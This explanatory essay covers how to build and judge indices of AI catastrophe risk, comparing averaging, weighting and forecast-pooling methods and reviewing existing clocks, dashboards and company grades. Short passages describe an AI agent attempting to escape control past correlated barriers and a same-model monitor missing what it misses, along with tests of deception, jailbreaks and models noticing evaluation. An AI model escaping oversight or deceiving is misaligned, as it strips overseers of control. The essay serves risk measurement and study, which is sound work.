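INFORM, a joint project of the European Commission, the United Nations and humanitarian organisations, uses geometric averaging to rate the risk of humanitarian crisis in 191 countries. It combines three dimensions:

risk = (hazard and exposure)^(1/3) × (vulnerability)^(1/3) × (lack of coping capacity)^(1/3)

As in the AI example, the risk is zero if any one of the three is zero. A cyclone, for instance, is no threat where nobody lives or where everyone has a storm-proof house.

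Lagüera González and Smallenbroek explain that the index's developers wanted to emphasise the highest risks when combining individual indicators. Because a geometric mean leans toward its lowest inputs, the developers reverse the scores so that a low number means high risk, average them geometrically, and then reverse the result. In the AI example, scores of 90, 10 and 80 become 10, 90 and 20. Their geometric mean is 26.2, which reverses to 73.8.

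The same three scores thus produce 41.6 or 73.8, and the keepers could truthfully call either one a geometric mean. The plain version suits conditions that must coincide, because one strong defence lowers the result, while the reversed version suits separate hazards, such as floods and earthquakes, because one severe hazard raises it. An AI index would need the plain kind of formula for the conditions within each route to catastrophe and the reversed kind for combining the routes.

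Averaging separate hazards can still hide how severe the worst ones are. Japan has the highest natural hazard score in the INFORM index, but that score is only 8.3 out of 10, even though four of its seven hazards score above 9. The auditors suggested that the developers might count only each country's three worst hazards. An index of AI danger could have a similar problem if it averaged a severe risk of engineered pandemics with several minor risks.

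### Stated weights and actual influence

The indicator's maintainers can also give the inputs unequal weights. In the budget allocation method, each expert distributes a fixed number of points, such as 100, among the inputs. In the analytic hierarchy process, experts compare inputs two at a time and judge how many times more important one is than the other. Factor analysis derives weights from correlations in the data, which corrects for overlap between inputs but doesn't measure their importance.

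Different methods for setting weights can produce widely different results. The OECD handbook applies several of them to the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, which has eight indicators. Technology exports received 6% of the weight under factor analysis and 21% under the analytic hierarchy process. Equal weights, the most common choice, avoid the need to pick among these methods, but they still determine how much each topic counts. If an index gives equal weight to five capability tests and one measure of safeguards, capability makes up five sixths of the index.

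Even weights that everyone accepts may not do what people expect. In an arithmetic mean, a weight is a rate of exchange. If capability has a weight of 50% and safeguard weakness 25%, a one-point rise in capability cancels a two-point fall in safeguard weakness. How much an input influences the index also depends on how much it varies and on whether it moves together with the others. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, proposed measuring that influence with the correlation ratio, which the statistician Karl Pearson described in 1905:

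S = variance of (average index score at each value of the input) / variance of the index

For a university ranking, this means grouping universities with the same score on one input, such as teachers per student, and averaging the overall scores in each group. S is near 0 if those averages hardly differ between groups, because the input then barely helps you predict a university's overall score, and S is 1 if the input completely determines the overall score.

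In the 2008 ranking by the Times Higher Education Supplement, the ratio of teachers to students had a weight of 20%. Paruolo and colleagues found that it had only 9% of the influence, after rescaling the six inputs' values of S to add up to 100%. *Weights and importance in linear aggregation*, a shorter paper on the same work by Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo, reports that employers' opinions had a weight of 10% but an influence of 24%. This is presumably because employers tend to admire the same universities as academics, whose opinions the ranking also counted.

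Adjusting the weights may not fix this. Paruolo and colleagues calculated, for five indices, the weights that would give each input its intended influence. In four of them, at least one weight would have had to be negative, so a university or country would have lost points for doing better on that input.

In the AI example, inputs with equal weights could still have unequal influence on how the index changes over time. Suppose the three inputs vary independently, with standard deviations of 20 points for capability, 10 for safeguard weakness and 2 for exposure. Their shares of the index's variance are proportional to the squared standard deviations, which are 400, 100 and 4. Capability therefore accounts for 79% of the variance, safeguard weakness for 20% and exposure for 1%. A reader who saw three equal weights would not expect the index to reflect mostly capability.

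That isn't necessarily a fault in a danger index. If exposure hasn't changed, it shouldn't move the index, but it could still matter a great deal in a year when it did change. Each input's influence is also hard to estimate from ten yearly readings, especially if all the inputs have been rising together. Still, the index's keepers could easily publish each input's influence beside its weight, and a large gap between the two would at least prompt them to explain it.

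### Adding up probabilities

None of these averages gives the probability of a catastrophe in a given year. A score of 60 has no unit, and a rise from 60 to 66 doesn't mean that a catastrophe is 10% more likely. An index whose headline number is a probability has to start from probabilities, usually by listing the pathways to a catastrophe and estimating the chance of each one per year.

Suppose three pathways to catastrophe have yearly probabilities of 0.2%, 0.1% and 0.05%. If they are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.998 × 0.999 × 0.9995, or about 99.65%, which leaves a hazard of about 0.35%. The pathways need no weights, because each one's probability determines how much it contributes. If the first probability doubles to 0.4%, the hazard rises to about 0.55%.

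The pathways might not be independent, however. The total is highest if no two catastrophes ever happen in the same year, in which case it is the sum, 0.35%. It is lowest, at 0.2%, if the two rarer catastrophes happen only in years when the most common one also happens. If half of the rarer catastrophes fall in such years and the rest never coincide with another, the total is 0.2% + 0.05% + 0.025%, or 0.275%. The highest possible total is therefore less than twice the lowest, and assuming independence gives a figure close to the highest.

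Ignoring dependence within a pathway can cause a far larger error. Suppose the 0.2% comes from a 20% yearly chance that an AI agent makes a serious attempt to escape control, multiplied by the chance that two barriers both fail. Each barrier fails one time in ten, so if the failures are unrelated, both fail one time in a hundred. If the same weakness defeats both barriers, they fail together one time in ten, which raises the pathway's chance to 2% and the total hazard from 0.35% to about 2.1%. If the second barrier always holds when the first one fails, the pathway's chance is zero and the total falls to 0.15%.

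The range from 0.15% to 2.1% comes entirely from assumptions about how the two barriers are related, because the individual failure rates are held fixed. The people who maintain the indicator should therefore spend more effort checking whether safeguards share a weakness than whether two pathways overlap. For example, a monitor built from the same model as the agent it watches might well miss whatever the agent misses.

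Nobody can list every pathway to catastrophe, so the indicator's maintainers can add an entry for unknown ones, but its value would be a guess. The probability of each listed pathway also has to come from people's judgement, and combining the estimates of people who disagree is a separate problem.

### Rerunning the index

Every stage so far has involved choices that reasonable people could make differently. The seventh step of the OECD handbook tests the effect of these choices in two parts. Uncertainty analysis recalculates the index under many combinations of choices to show how much the result varies. Sensitivity analysis then measures how much of that variation comes from each choice.

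The keepers list the alternatives for each choice, such as which inputs to include, how to fill gaps, how to normalise, what weights to use and how to average. A computer then picks one alternative for each choice at random, calculates the index, and repeats this thousands of times. Eight combinations are enough to illustrate this for the AI example. Each uses one of the two kinds of mean, and the weights are either equal or a half for one of the three inputs and a quarter for each of the others.

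| Weights | Arithmetic, weakness 10 | Arithmetic, weakness 40 | Geometric, weakness 10 | Geometric, weakness 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 60 | 70 | 42 | 66 |
| Half on capability | 67.5 | 75 | 50 | 71 |
| Half on safeguards | 47.5 | 62.5 | 29 | 58 |
| Half on exposure | 65 | 72.5 | 49 | 69 |

All eight formulas show the index rising after the attackers' new trick, by between 7.5 and 29 points. The level depends heavily on the formula, ranging from 29 to 67.5 before the trick and from 58 to 75 afterwards. Because these ranges overlap, someone who saw only the ranges might conclude that the danger hadn't clearly changed. The index's keepers should therefore publish a range for the change as well as for the reading, calculating each change with the same formula in both years.

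The table also shows roughly how much the reading depends on the choice of mean and weights. With safeguard weakness at 10, switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean lowers the reading by 16 to 18 points, and changing the weights moves it by up to 21, so the keepers would need to defend both choices.

The choice of mean can matter even more in real data. When the OECD handbook ranked 23 countries on the Technology Achievement Index with equal weights, South Korea came fifth with an arithmetic mean and sixteenth with a geometric one. Korea earned almost nothing from licensing its technology abroad, and a very low score pulls down a geometric mean more than an arithmetic one.

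Lagüera González and Smallenbroek ran such an analysis in their audit of the INFORM index. They recalculated the index 5,000 times, with different ways of filling gaps in the data, a small technical change to the geometric mean, and weights up to 25% above or below the official ones. Only 9 of the 191 countries had scores that varied by more than one point on the ten-point scale, and 17 most often landed in a different risk class. They called this an excellent result, but they didn't try the arithmetic mean, so their test left out the choice that moved South Korea by eleven places.

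An uncertainty analysis covers only the alternatives that someone chose to include, and the people who maintain an index have an interest in a narrow range. It would help if they let critics nominate alternatives before the analysis is run and published their reasons for rejecting any. The range for an AI hazard would be very wide, since one assumption about two barriers can change the estimate more than tenfold. Publishing the full range would at least discourage newspapers from reporting a move from 0.35% to 0.36% as a meaningful change.

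### One number or a dashboard

In the last three steps of the OECD handbook, an index's developers break the finished number into its components, compare it with other measures and choose how to present it. Breaking it down shows how much an average can hide. Finland scores 74 on the Technology Achievement Index and Japan 70, but their component scores differ widely. Finland scores 19 for patents and 86 for internet use, while Japan scores 100 and 21. A minister in either country would learn more from these component scores than from the totals.

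Some specialists therefore think that statisticians should publish a good set of indicators and stop there. According to the OECD handbook, their main objection to combining the indicators is that the weights are arbitrary. The handbook also quotes a remark that official statisticians may resent seeing their work disappear behind "a single number of dubious significance". A commission led by the economist Joseph Stiglitz, quoted by Paruolo and colleagues, accepted that the makers of composite indices often publish their weights openly, but complained that they seldom state or justify the value judgements the weights contain.

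Supporters of a single number argue that it can capture something real, and that it attracts the press and, through the press, politicians. Their best example is the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. It drew attention to education and life expectancy in a way that separate tables had not. The economist Amartya Sen at first thought the index too crude, but came to accept it because it drew that attention.

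A published rule for combining measurements makes it harder to quote them selectively. Without one, people will combine the figures on a dashboard themselves or pick the one they like. Given risk scores of 90, 10 and 80, a campaigner would quote the 90 and a company would quote the 10, and both would be accurate. Limiting this selection is a better reason for an AI index than attracting attention, which the Doomsday Clock does without measuring anything. However, averaging the three scores gives 60, which hides the fact that nearly all the protection comes from one set of safeguards. Three scores of 60 would have the same average but call for quite different action.

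The objection that weights are arbitrary applies much less to a sum of probabilities. Nobody can show that capability deserves 40% of an index rather than 30%, but people can use evidence to argue about whether two barriers share a weakness. This is another reason to make the yearly hazard the headline number, with its range beside it and the pathways and measurements behind it listed below. The same page could show capability, safeguard weakness and exposure as three separate scores, because averaging them would add nothing useful.

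## AI risk clocks, scores and dashboards already in use

Several organisations already publish a number or a display about AI danger. The Automated AI Risk Outlook gives a probability of catastrophe. The instruments below, a clock and scoring systems for AI models, companies or company documents, do not.

### The IMD AI Safety Clock

IMD, a business school in Lausanne, launched its clock in September 2024 and modelled it on the Doomsday Clock. It covers one danger, "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence", which IMD uses to mean AI systems that act without human oversight and could cause significant harm. IMD (2025) defines midnight as the moment when such a system "could become uncontrollable or dangerously misaligned with human interests".

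This definition is partly circular, since it already describes the system as uncontrolled. It also requires only that harm be possible, so someone who thinks today's AI agents could already do significant harm might reasonably put the clock past midnight. The project's main page, IMD's *AI Safety Clock*, uses slightly different wording, defining midnight as the point where uncontrolled AI "could inflict significant harm". Neither version specifies a number of deaths, a financial loss or a test that would show midnight had arrived.

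The team groups its evidence under three dimensions. Sophistication is how well AI reasons and solves problems, autonomy is how far it works without people, and execution is its ability to act on the world, for example through robots, infrastructure or weapons. A private dashboard tracks more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds. To set the clock, the team combines this tracking with its own desk research and experts' opinions, and takes account of regulation and company safety policies.

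| Setting | Minutes to midnight | Change | Approximate minutes per month since the last setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 | – | – |
| December 2024 | 26 | −3 | 1.0 |
| February 2025 | 24 | −2 | 0.9 |
| September 2025 | 20 | −4 | 0.6 |
| March 2026 | 18 | −2 | 0.3 |

The clock still stood at 18 minutes in September 2026, and IMD appears not to have moved it since.

IMD says its clock blends measurements with expert opinion, but it has published no scores for the three dimensions, no weights, and no rule for converting evidence into minutes. Its table of the clock's first year describes each dimension only in a phrase, with execution going from "Limited physical-world impact" to "Defense ties and emerging military use". The number of developments cited does not determine how far the clock moves. IMD (2024) attributed the first move, of three minutes, to three developments: better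 AI agents, open-source models, and closer ties between AI companies and the defence sector. Two months later, IMD listed five developments and moved the clock by two minutes.

The clock's pace is also hard to reconcile with IMD's explanations. In March 2026 IMD (2026) called the pace of model releases "relentless" and wrote that the use of AI in weapons had entered "a dangerous new phase". Yet the clock had been moving at about a third of its early speed, or half its early speed when measured as a share of the time remaining. The slowdown may be justified, because the European Union was starting to enforce its AI law and IMD treats regulation as a reason to slow the clock. But IMD didn't say how many minutes it attributed to the law, so readers can't tell whether regulation slowed the clock or the team just started moving it less for similar developments.

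Some of the March evidence has little obvious connection with uncontrolled AI. IMD mentions 4,000 job cuts at the payments company Block, a UN report on the risk to women's jobs, and China's share of humanoid robot sales. A study in which AI models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises seems much more relevant. IMD includes all of these in the same long narrative and doesn't indicate which ones moved the clock.

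IMD describes the clock as a signal of trends rather than a forecast. On the clock's main page, it dismisses most predictions about general AI as speculative opinion and promises a more rigorous approach. That promise is hard to accept, because one of the predictions IMD cites, Geoffrey Hinton's 10% chance of human extinction within 30 years, at least specifies an event and a deadline, while the clock's reading of 18 minutes specifies neither.

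The March article names some developments that could move the clock next, such as agents running continuously across organisations with little oversight, or models starting to coordinate with other AI systems. This list is close to a rule, and if IMD had also said how many minutes each development would move the clock, outsiders could have checked its next decision.

### The Center for AI Safety's Risk Index

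The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, runs the same tests on many companies' models and publishes the results on an AI Dashboard. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, which announced the dashboard in late 2025, its Risk Index combines six tests:

- **Virology Capabilities Test, refusal set:** how useful the model is for answering biology questions that could serve medicine or weapons
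- **Agent Red Teaming:** how well the model resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past its safeguards
- **Humanity's Last Exam, miscalibration:** how overconfident it is on difficult academic questions
- **MASK:** how easily pressure makes it give answers it knows to be false
- **Machiavelli:** how much it deceives and exploits others in text-based scenarios
- **TextQuests Harm:** how likely it is to do intentional harm in text adventure games

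The index is the unweighted average of the six scores, on a scale from 0 to 100 where lower is safer. Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, scored best, at 33.6. Anthropic has released considerably stronger models since, so that figure is of little use for judging the models people use now.

The formula is easy to follow, but like any plain average, it lets a good score on one trait offset a bad score on another, even when the traits are as different as usefulness for dangerous virology and overconfidence about academic questions. The virology test also can't distinguish refusal from ignorance, so a small model that knows no virology, and is therefore no use to an attacker, gets a good score even if it would try to answer any question.

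The best score may also be too favorable. The newsletter mentions that Anthropic's audit found Opus 4.5 tended to notice when it was being evaluated, and at least three of the six tests put the model in an artificial setting.

The ranking helps someone choose between models, but it is harder to turn into a measure of risk for the whole world. Suppose nine models score 30 and one scores 90, so the average is 36. If companies release ten more models that score 30, the average falls to 33, but an attacker can still use the model that scores 90. Using the highest score would fix that problem, but neither figure depends on how many copies of a model are running or what they have access to. A company could connect ten times as many agents to bank accounts and power stations without changing the index.

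The Risk Index also leaves out most of what a model can do. The dashboard ranks capabilities separately, and when it launched, Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked first for both text and vision but ninth for safety. If two models have equally weak restraint, the more capable one is more worrying, but readers have to combine the capability and safety rankings themselves. A third part of the dashboard tracks automation, including how many paid freelance projects AI agents can complete across 23 kinds of job. This gives some indication of how soon AI could replace human workers, but little indication of whether it would be safe.

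### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

The Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, run by the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, combines measures of models' capability and restraint. It covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers.

Each model gets a Capability Score for what it could do in a domain and a Safety Score for how well its safeguards work and how safely it behaves. The Risk Index is high when capability is high and safety is low. Concordia's summary of the report doesn't give the exact formula, but a made-up one can illustrate the idea. If the index were capability multiplied by the fraction by which safety falls short of 100, a model with a capability of 80 and a safety score of 75 would get 80 × 0.25, or 20. A successor with a capability of 90 and the same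 safety score would get 22.5. Growth in capability alone can therefore raise the index, which fits the report's finding that models that reason step by step were far more capable than other models but about equally safe.

According to the report, the index rose over one year by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biological risks, 17% in chemical risks and 50% in loss of control. These percentages are increases in the cumulative maximum, the highest index that any model had reached so far, so the 38% rise doesn't mean that a biological catastrophe became 38% more likely.

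A cumulative maximum can never fall. This makes sense for a model that anyone can download, because copies stay in circulation whatever the developer does later. It makes less sense for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, because the line would stay where it was even if the developer added a good filter or withdrew the model.

One reckless developer could also raise the maximum even if all the others improved. The GPT and Claude families had a low index in every domain throughout the year. DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose and then fell in three of the four domains, and xAI's Grok rose sharply in loss of control. Tracking the worst model makes sense for misuse, but for accidents and loss of control, a model with ten users should count for less than one with a hundred million.

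The underlying tests also limit the index, since a change in their mix could move it a good deal. On a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities, the top score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 in a year, which is close to saturation, while on another cyber test it rose only from 25 to 40. In biology, 40% of models refused more than four fifths of the harmful requests on one test, but only 15% did so on another.

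These are no longer the platform's latest results. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reports that version 2.0 launched on 19 July 2026 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. Anyone comparing the two versions should first check whether Concordia ran both on the same models.

### Grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on how responsibly they develop AI. The fourth edition, from July, covers nine companies in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

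The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June from published documents, test results, news reports and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then read the evidence in the domains they knew and gave each company a letter grade from F (0) to A+ (4.3). They could weight the indicators within a domain as they chose. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain and then averaged the six domain scores. The table compares the results with the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

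| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | F (0.33) |

Some small changes look larger as letter grades. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because its score fell by 0.03, to just below the C+ boundary. The institute's text still lists OpenAI's grade as a C+, while its scorecard lists a C. The scorecard is probably right, since every other letter grade matches the score rounded down.

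Outsiders can't fully recompute the scores. Anthropic's six domain letter grades average 2.55 when converted to numbers, but its published score is 2.66. The gap presumably comes from rounding the domain averages down to letters. The institute keeps the individual experts' grades confidential, so outsiders can't confirm this or see how much the experts disagreed.

Comparing the two editions also takes some care. The eight companies in both averaged 1.56 in December and 1.39 in July. Including Mistral lowers the July average to 1.27, so adding a company would account for two fifths of the apparent decline. The institute also added one expert and two indicators, on major safety incidents and on military use. The experts explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, although several of the other companies also seek defence work. Experts who choose their own weights may apply an indicator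 only to the company that brings it to mind.

All six domains count equally in the total. Anthropic has a D+ for existential safety, the domain most relevant to catastrophe, and a B+ for information sharing. A D+ for both would lower its total by about a third of a point. One of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Answering is reasonable evidence of openness but has little to do with whether anyone can control a superintelligence.

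Even if the grades measured companies' conduct perfectly, they would not measure how dangerous the companies' systems are. Anthropic's score barely changed between the two editions, although the July report describes how the company's Mythos system had meanwhile found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities and written working attacks, some for less than $50 a run. An index of danger should have reflected this, but a conduct grade need not, because a company can build something more dangerous while following the same procedures. A careful company may also be a greater hazard than a careless one if its systems are more dangerous, so Anthropic's C+ and Mistral's F don't show which company adds more to the risk of catastrophe.

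Mistral told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the grading penalises open models, whose business users can build in the safety controls they need. One indicator does favour closed models, because it measures whether a company stops customers from removing safeguards by further training. But most of the experts' criticism of Mistral is unrelated to openness. The company hasn't published a safety framework, its leaders play down the most serious risks, and its models do poorly on safety tests. Z.ai and Alibaba also release open models, and both scored higher.

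The institute wants the grades to change how companies behave. Its president, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions. If so, the index could be useful even if it doesn't measure danger.

### Percentages for safety frameworks

A narrower rating covers only companies' safety frameworks, which set out how the companies will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit whose criteria the Future of Life Institute also uses for one domain of its AI Safety Index.

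Each criterion gets a score from 0%, if the framework doesn't mention it, to 100%, if the framework meets the highest standard. Vague wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a firm promise. The researchers then take a weighted average within each of four dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Each dimension counts for a quarter of the total.

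Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18% and Cohere came last with 8%. A company with the median score could triple it to 54% if its framework matched the best company's on each criterion.

These ratings are much easier to check than the letter grades. Anthropic's four dimension scores are 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%, which average to its overall score of 34%. The researchers publish the weights. They also publish the score, their reasoning and passages from the framework for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion. A company that thinks it deserved 50% rather than 25% on a criterion can point to the sentence the researchers misread and work out how much its total should change.

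The two ratings rank Google DeepMind and Meta differently. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead, at 21% to 20%, while the institute's letter grades put Google DeepMind well ahead, at 2.01 to 1.32. The researchers say they read only the frameworks, and that Google DeepMind's leaves more to the company's discretion. The institute also considers published research, testing and conduct. Most of the difference seems to come from what each group rated. On safety frameworks alone, the institute's experts gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−.

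A high percentage would show that a company had made detailed promises, but not that the promises were good or that the company would keep them. A company could get a high score for defining a precise danger threshold, even if it set the threshold so high that no model would ever reach it. A draft of xAI's framework had specific capability thresholds, which the final version left out, and the company's Grok 4 model exceeded those thresholds on cyber tests. Removing the thresholds could lower xAI's rating, but the test results couldn't, even though they are better evidence of danger.

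The published percentages are also out of date. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the framework that had scored 34%. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings that July.

### Measurements without a total

The UK AI Security Institute's trends report charts test results separately for each area and has no overall score. One chart groups hacking tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. In 2023, models completed tasks that require less than a year's experience, and in 2025 they completed some that usually require more than ten years. The share of hour-long software tasks that models completed rose from less than 5% in late 2023 to more than 40%. In biology and chemistry, models now do better than experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions and solving laboratory problems.

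Each of these figures can be interpreted on its own, and a mistake in the biology tests can't distort the hacking result. The main charts show the best result so far, so, like Concordia's maximum, they can't fall. That is more defensible here than in Concordia's case because the institute is charting what AI has been able to do rather than how dangerous it currently is.

People can quote selectively from the institute's dashboard, as they can from any dashboard without a total. The institute gives no probability of catastrophe that would settle whether the overall danger has grown.

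A display can also combine only measurements of the same kind of ability. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, shows more than a dozen measurements of AI's biological skills beside a composite Bio Capabilities Index. This index is easier to interpret than an average of scores on virology tests and text adventure games, and readers can see whether a rise comes from most of the tests or just one.

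### How the instruments compare

The table scores the six main instruments on five properties. A quantity is defined if two people could agree on what the number measures. Published data means the scores or evidence behind the reading. An instrument gets full credit for uncertainty only if its reading comes with a range. A claim is testable if a later observation or a repeated test could show it was wrong.

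| Instrument | Defined quantity | Published formula | Published data | Stated uncertainty | Testable claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMD AI Safety Clock | No | No | Partly: reasons, but no scores | In words only | No |
| Center for AI Safety's Risk Index | Yes: a model's average test score | Yes | Yes: test results | No range with the announced score | Yes, about models |
| Concordia AI's Risk Index | Yes: a model's capability set against its safety | Not in the summary | Partly: selected results in the summary | Not in the summary | Yes, about models |
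| Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index | Partly: quality of company conduct | Partly: averages, but no fixed weights | Partly: evidence, but not individual grades | In words only | Partly: the evidence, but not the grades |
| SaferAI's framework ratings | Yes: strength of written commitments | Yes | Yes: scores, quotations and reasons | In words only | Partly: others can rescore the documents |
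| UK AI Security Institute's trends report | Yes, for each measurement | No total to calculate | Partly: summary results | Partly: bounds on some figures | Yes, about models |

SaferAI's ratings do best on openness, but they are among the furthest from measuring the danger itself, since they cover only what companies have written down. IMD says its clock directly tracks the danger of uncontrolled AI, but the clock does worst on openness. The likely reason for both results is that publishing a complete method for scoring a document is far easier than publishing one for estimating the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

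Averaging the six instruments wouldn't produce a better index, because they measure different things and some of them share evidence. For example, the MASK honesty test is part of both the Center for AI Safety's index and Concordia's platform. The Future of Life Institute's experts see results from the Center for AI Safety's tests when they grade current harms, and SaferAI supplied evidence for their grades on safety frameworks. If a new generation of models did badly on MASK, several of these readings could get worse at once, and a newspaper might mistake this for agreement among independent monitors.

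## Building the index from forecasts

An index's maintainers can also ask forecasters for the probability of a catastrophe instead of using a formula. Each forecaster privately weighs the test results, incidents and safeguards, and the maintainers then pool, or combine, the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute takes this approach with AI models as the forecasters in its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) and with people in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP).

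### How AIRO works

AIRO's forecasters are the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with at most one from each model family. Even with that limit, the four models at the September launch came from only two companies, OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro) and Anthropic (Fable 5.1 and Opus 5).

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the models every week. According to its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources, and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and the main sources it relied on. The institute reports each model's forecasts separately and uses their unweighted median as the headline figure.

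AIRO defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, and an AI catastrophe as one whose proximate cause is AI, so a war that began over an AI-generated rumour might not qualify. The models give probabilities for periods ranging from the next six months to the rest of the century. They also forecast AI-enabled disempowerment of humanity and the total harm from AI-related incidents, including human-caused epidemics, cyber incidents and misaligned AI. Illness or economic damage can reach the thresholds for total harm even if few people die.

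The table sets the models' launch forecasts beside the median answers of LEAP's experts, who had considered similar questions a few months earlier.

| Period | AI catastrophe, AIRO | AI catastrophe, LEAP experts | Any catastrophe, AIRO | Any catastrophe, LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – | 0.04% | – |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | – |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
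| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

The 12-month figure is already a yearly hazard. The later figures imply a hazard of about 0.14% a year from then until the end of 2030, almost 0.3% a year over the following two decades, and 0.14% again after 2050. The models' forecasts therefore imply that the danger is very small now but will grow more than tenfold within a few years, which the 6% figure for 2050 doesn't show on its own.

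Opus 5's forecast for 2050 was much lower than those of the other three models. It gave 1.5%, and the highest forecast was GPT-6 Astra's 7.5%. The median was 6%, so the middle two forecasts added up to 12%. Neither could be above 7.5%, so both were at least 4.5%. The mean of all four was 5.25%.

Replacing GPT-6 Astra with a new model whose forecast matched Opus 5's would lower the reading from 6% to between 3% and 3.75%, with no change in the remaining models' forecasts. Whenever a model joins or leaves, the institute could run the old and new line-ups in the same week and publish both medians.

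### What the expert panel thinks

For LEAP's ninth wave, the institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments) between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It defined a catastrophe as more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period dying by the end of it.

The experts' 2% for 2050 is a third of AIRO's figure. Nearly all of the disagreement is about AI. Subtracting the AI column from the column for any cause gives a rough estimate of all other dangers (rough because medians don't subtract exactly), and the two groups nearly agree on these, at 2.5% for the models and 2.2% for the experts.

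The human groups also disagree with one another. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the public. But superforecasters were less worried than experts in a 2022 tournament that *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes. The median expert on various global dangers gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, compared with 9% for the median superforecaster. Their estimates for human extinction were 6% and 1%, respectively.

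The panel's written reasons help explain the spread. Optimists and pessimists disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into imposing protections before any event killed a tenth of humanity. Both groups agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk, because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

A median hides this kind of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) attributes about half of the variation in forecasts across all of LEAP's questions to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. A range that showed only a typical expert's uncertainty would leave out the disagreement.

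### Three pooling rules

Suppose three forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 20%. The mean is their sum divided by three. The median is the middle forecast. For the geometric mean of odds, the keepers first convert each probability p into odds:

o = p / (1 − p)

A probability of 20% becomes 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. They then multiply the n odds together, take the nth root and convert the result back:

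pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

The table shows the results for these three forecasts, and for two cases in which one forecaster becomes more extreme.

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 20% | 7.0% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| 0.01%, 1%, 20% | 7.0% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 40% | 13.7% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

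The same three opinions can therefore give a headline of 1% or 7%. A good argument for the mean is that if one of the three forecasters is right, and each is equally likely to be, the overall probability is 7%. An insurer who charged for a 1% risk would be badly short of money if the 20% forecast were correct. But the most worried forecaster supplies 95% of that 7%, so one campaigner on a small panel could nearly set the index alone.

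With the geometric mean of odds, a very confident sceptic has as much influence as a very worried forecaster. Replacing a forecast of 0.1% with one of 0.01% halves the result in the second row, although both forecasters would call the event extremely unlikely. The rule also fails at the extremes, because a single forecast of 0% makes the pooled probability zero however worried the other forecasters are, and a forecast of 100% has infinite odds.

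Of the ways to combine forecasts, the median is the least vulnerable to one dishonest member. But this resistance to outliers is also a serious fault in a warning system, because the median would stay at 1% even if the most worried forecaster moved from 20% to 90%, perhaps after seeing something alarming inside a company.

The choice also matters with real data. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports the answers of 1,321 AI researchers about the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Answers ranged from 0% to 100%, so the keepers couldn't calculate the geometric mean of odds without first changing the 0% and 100% answers.

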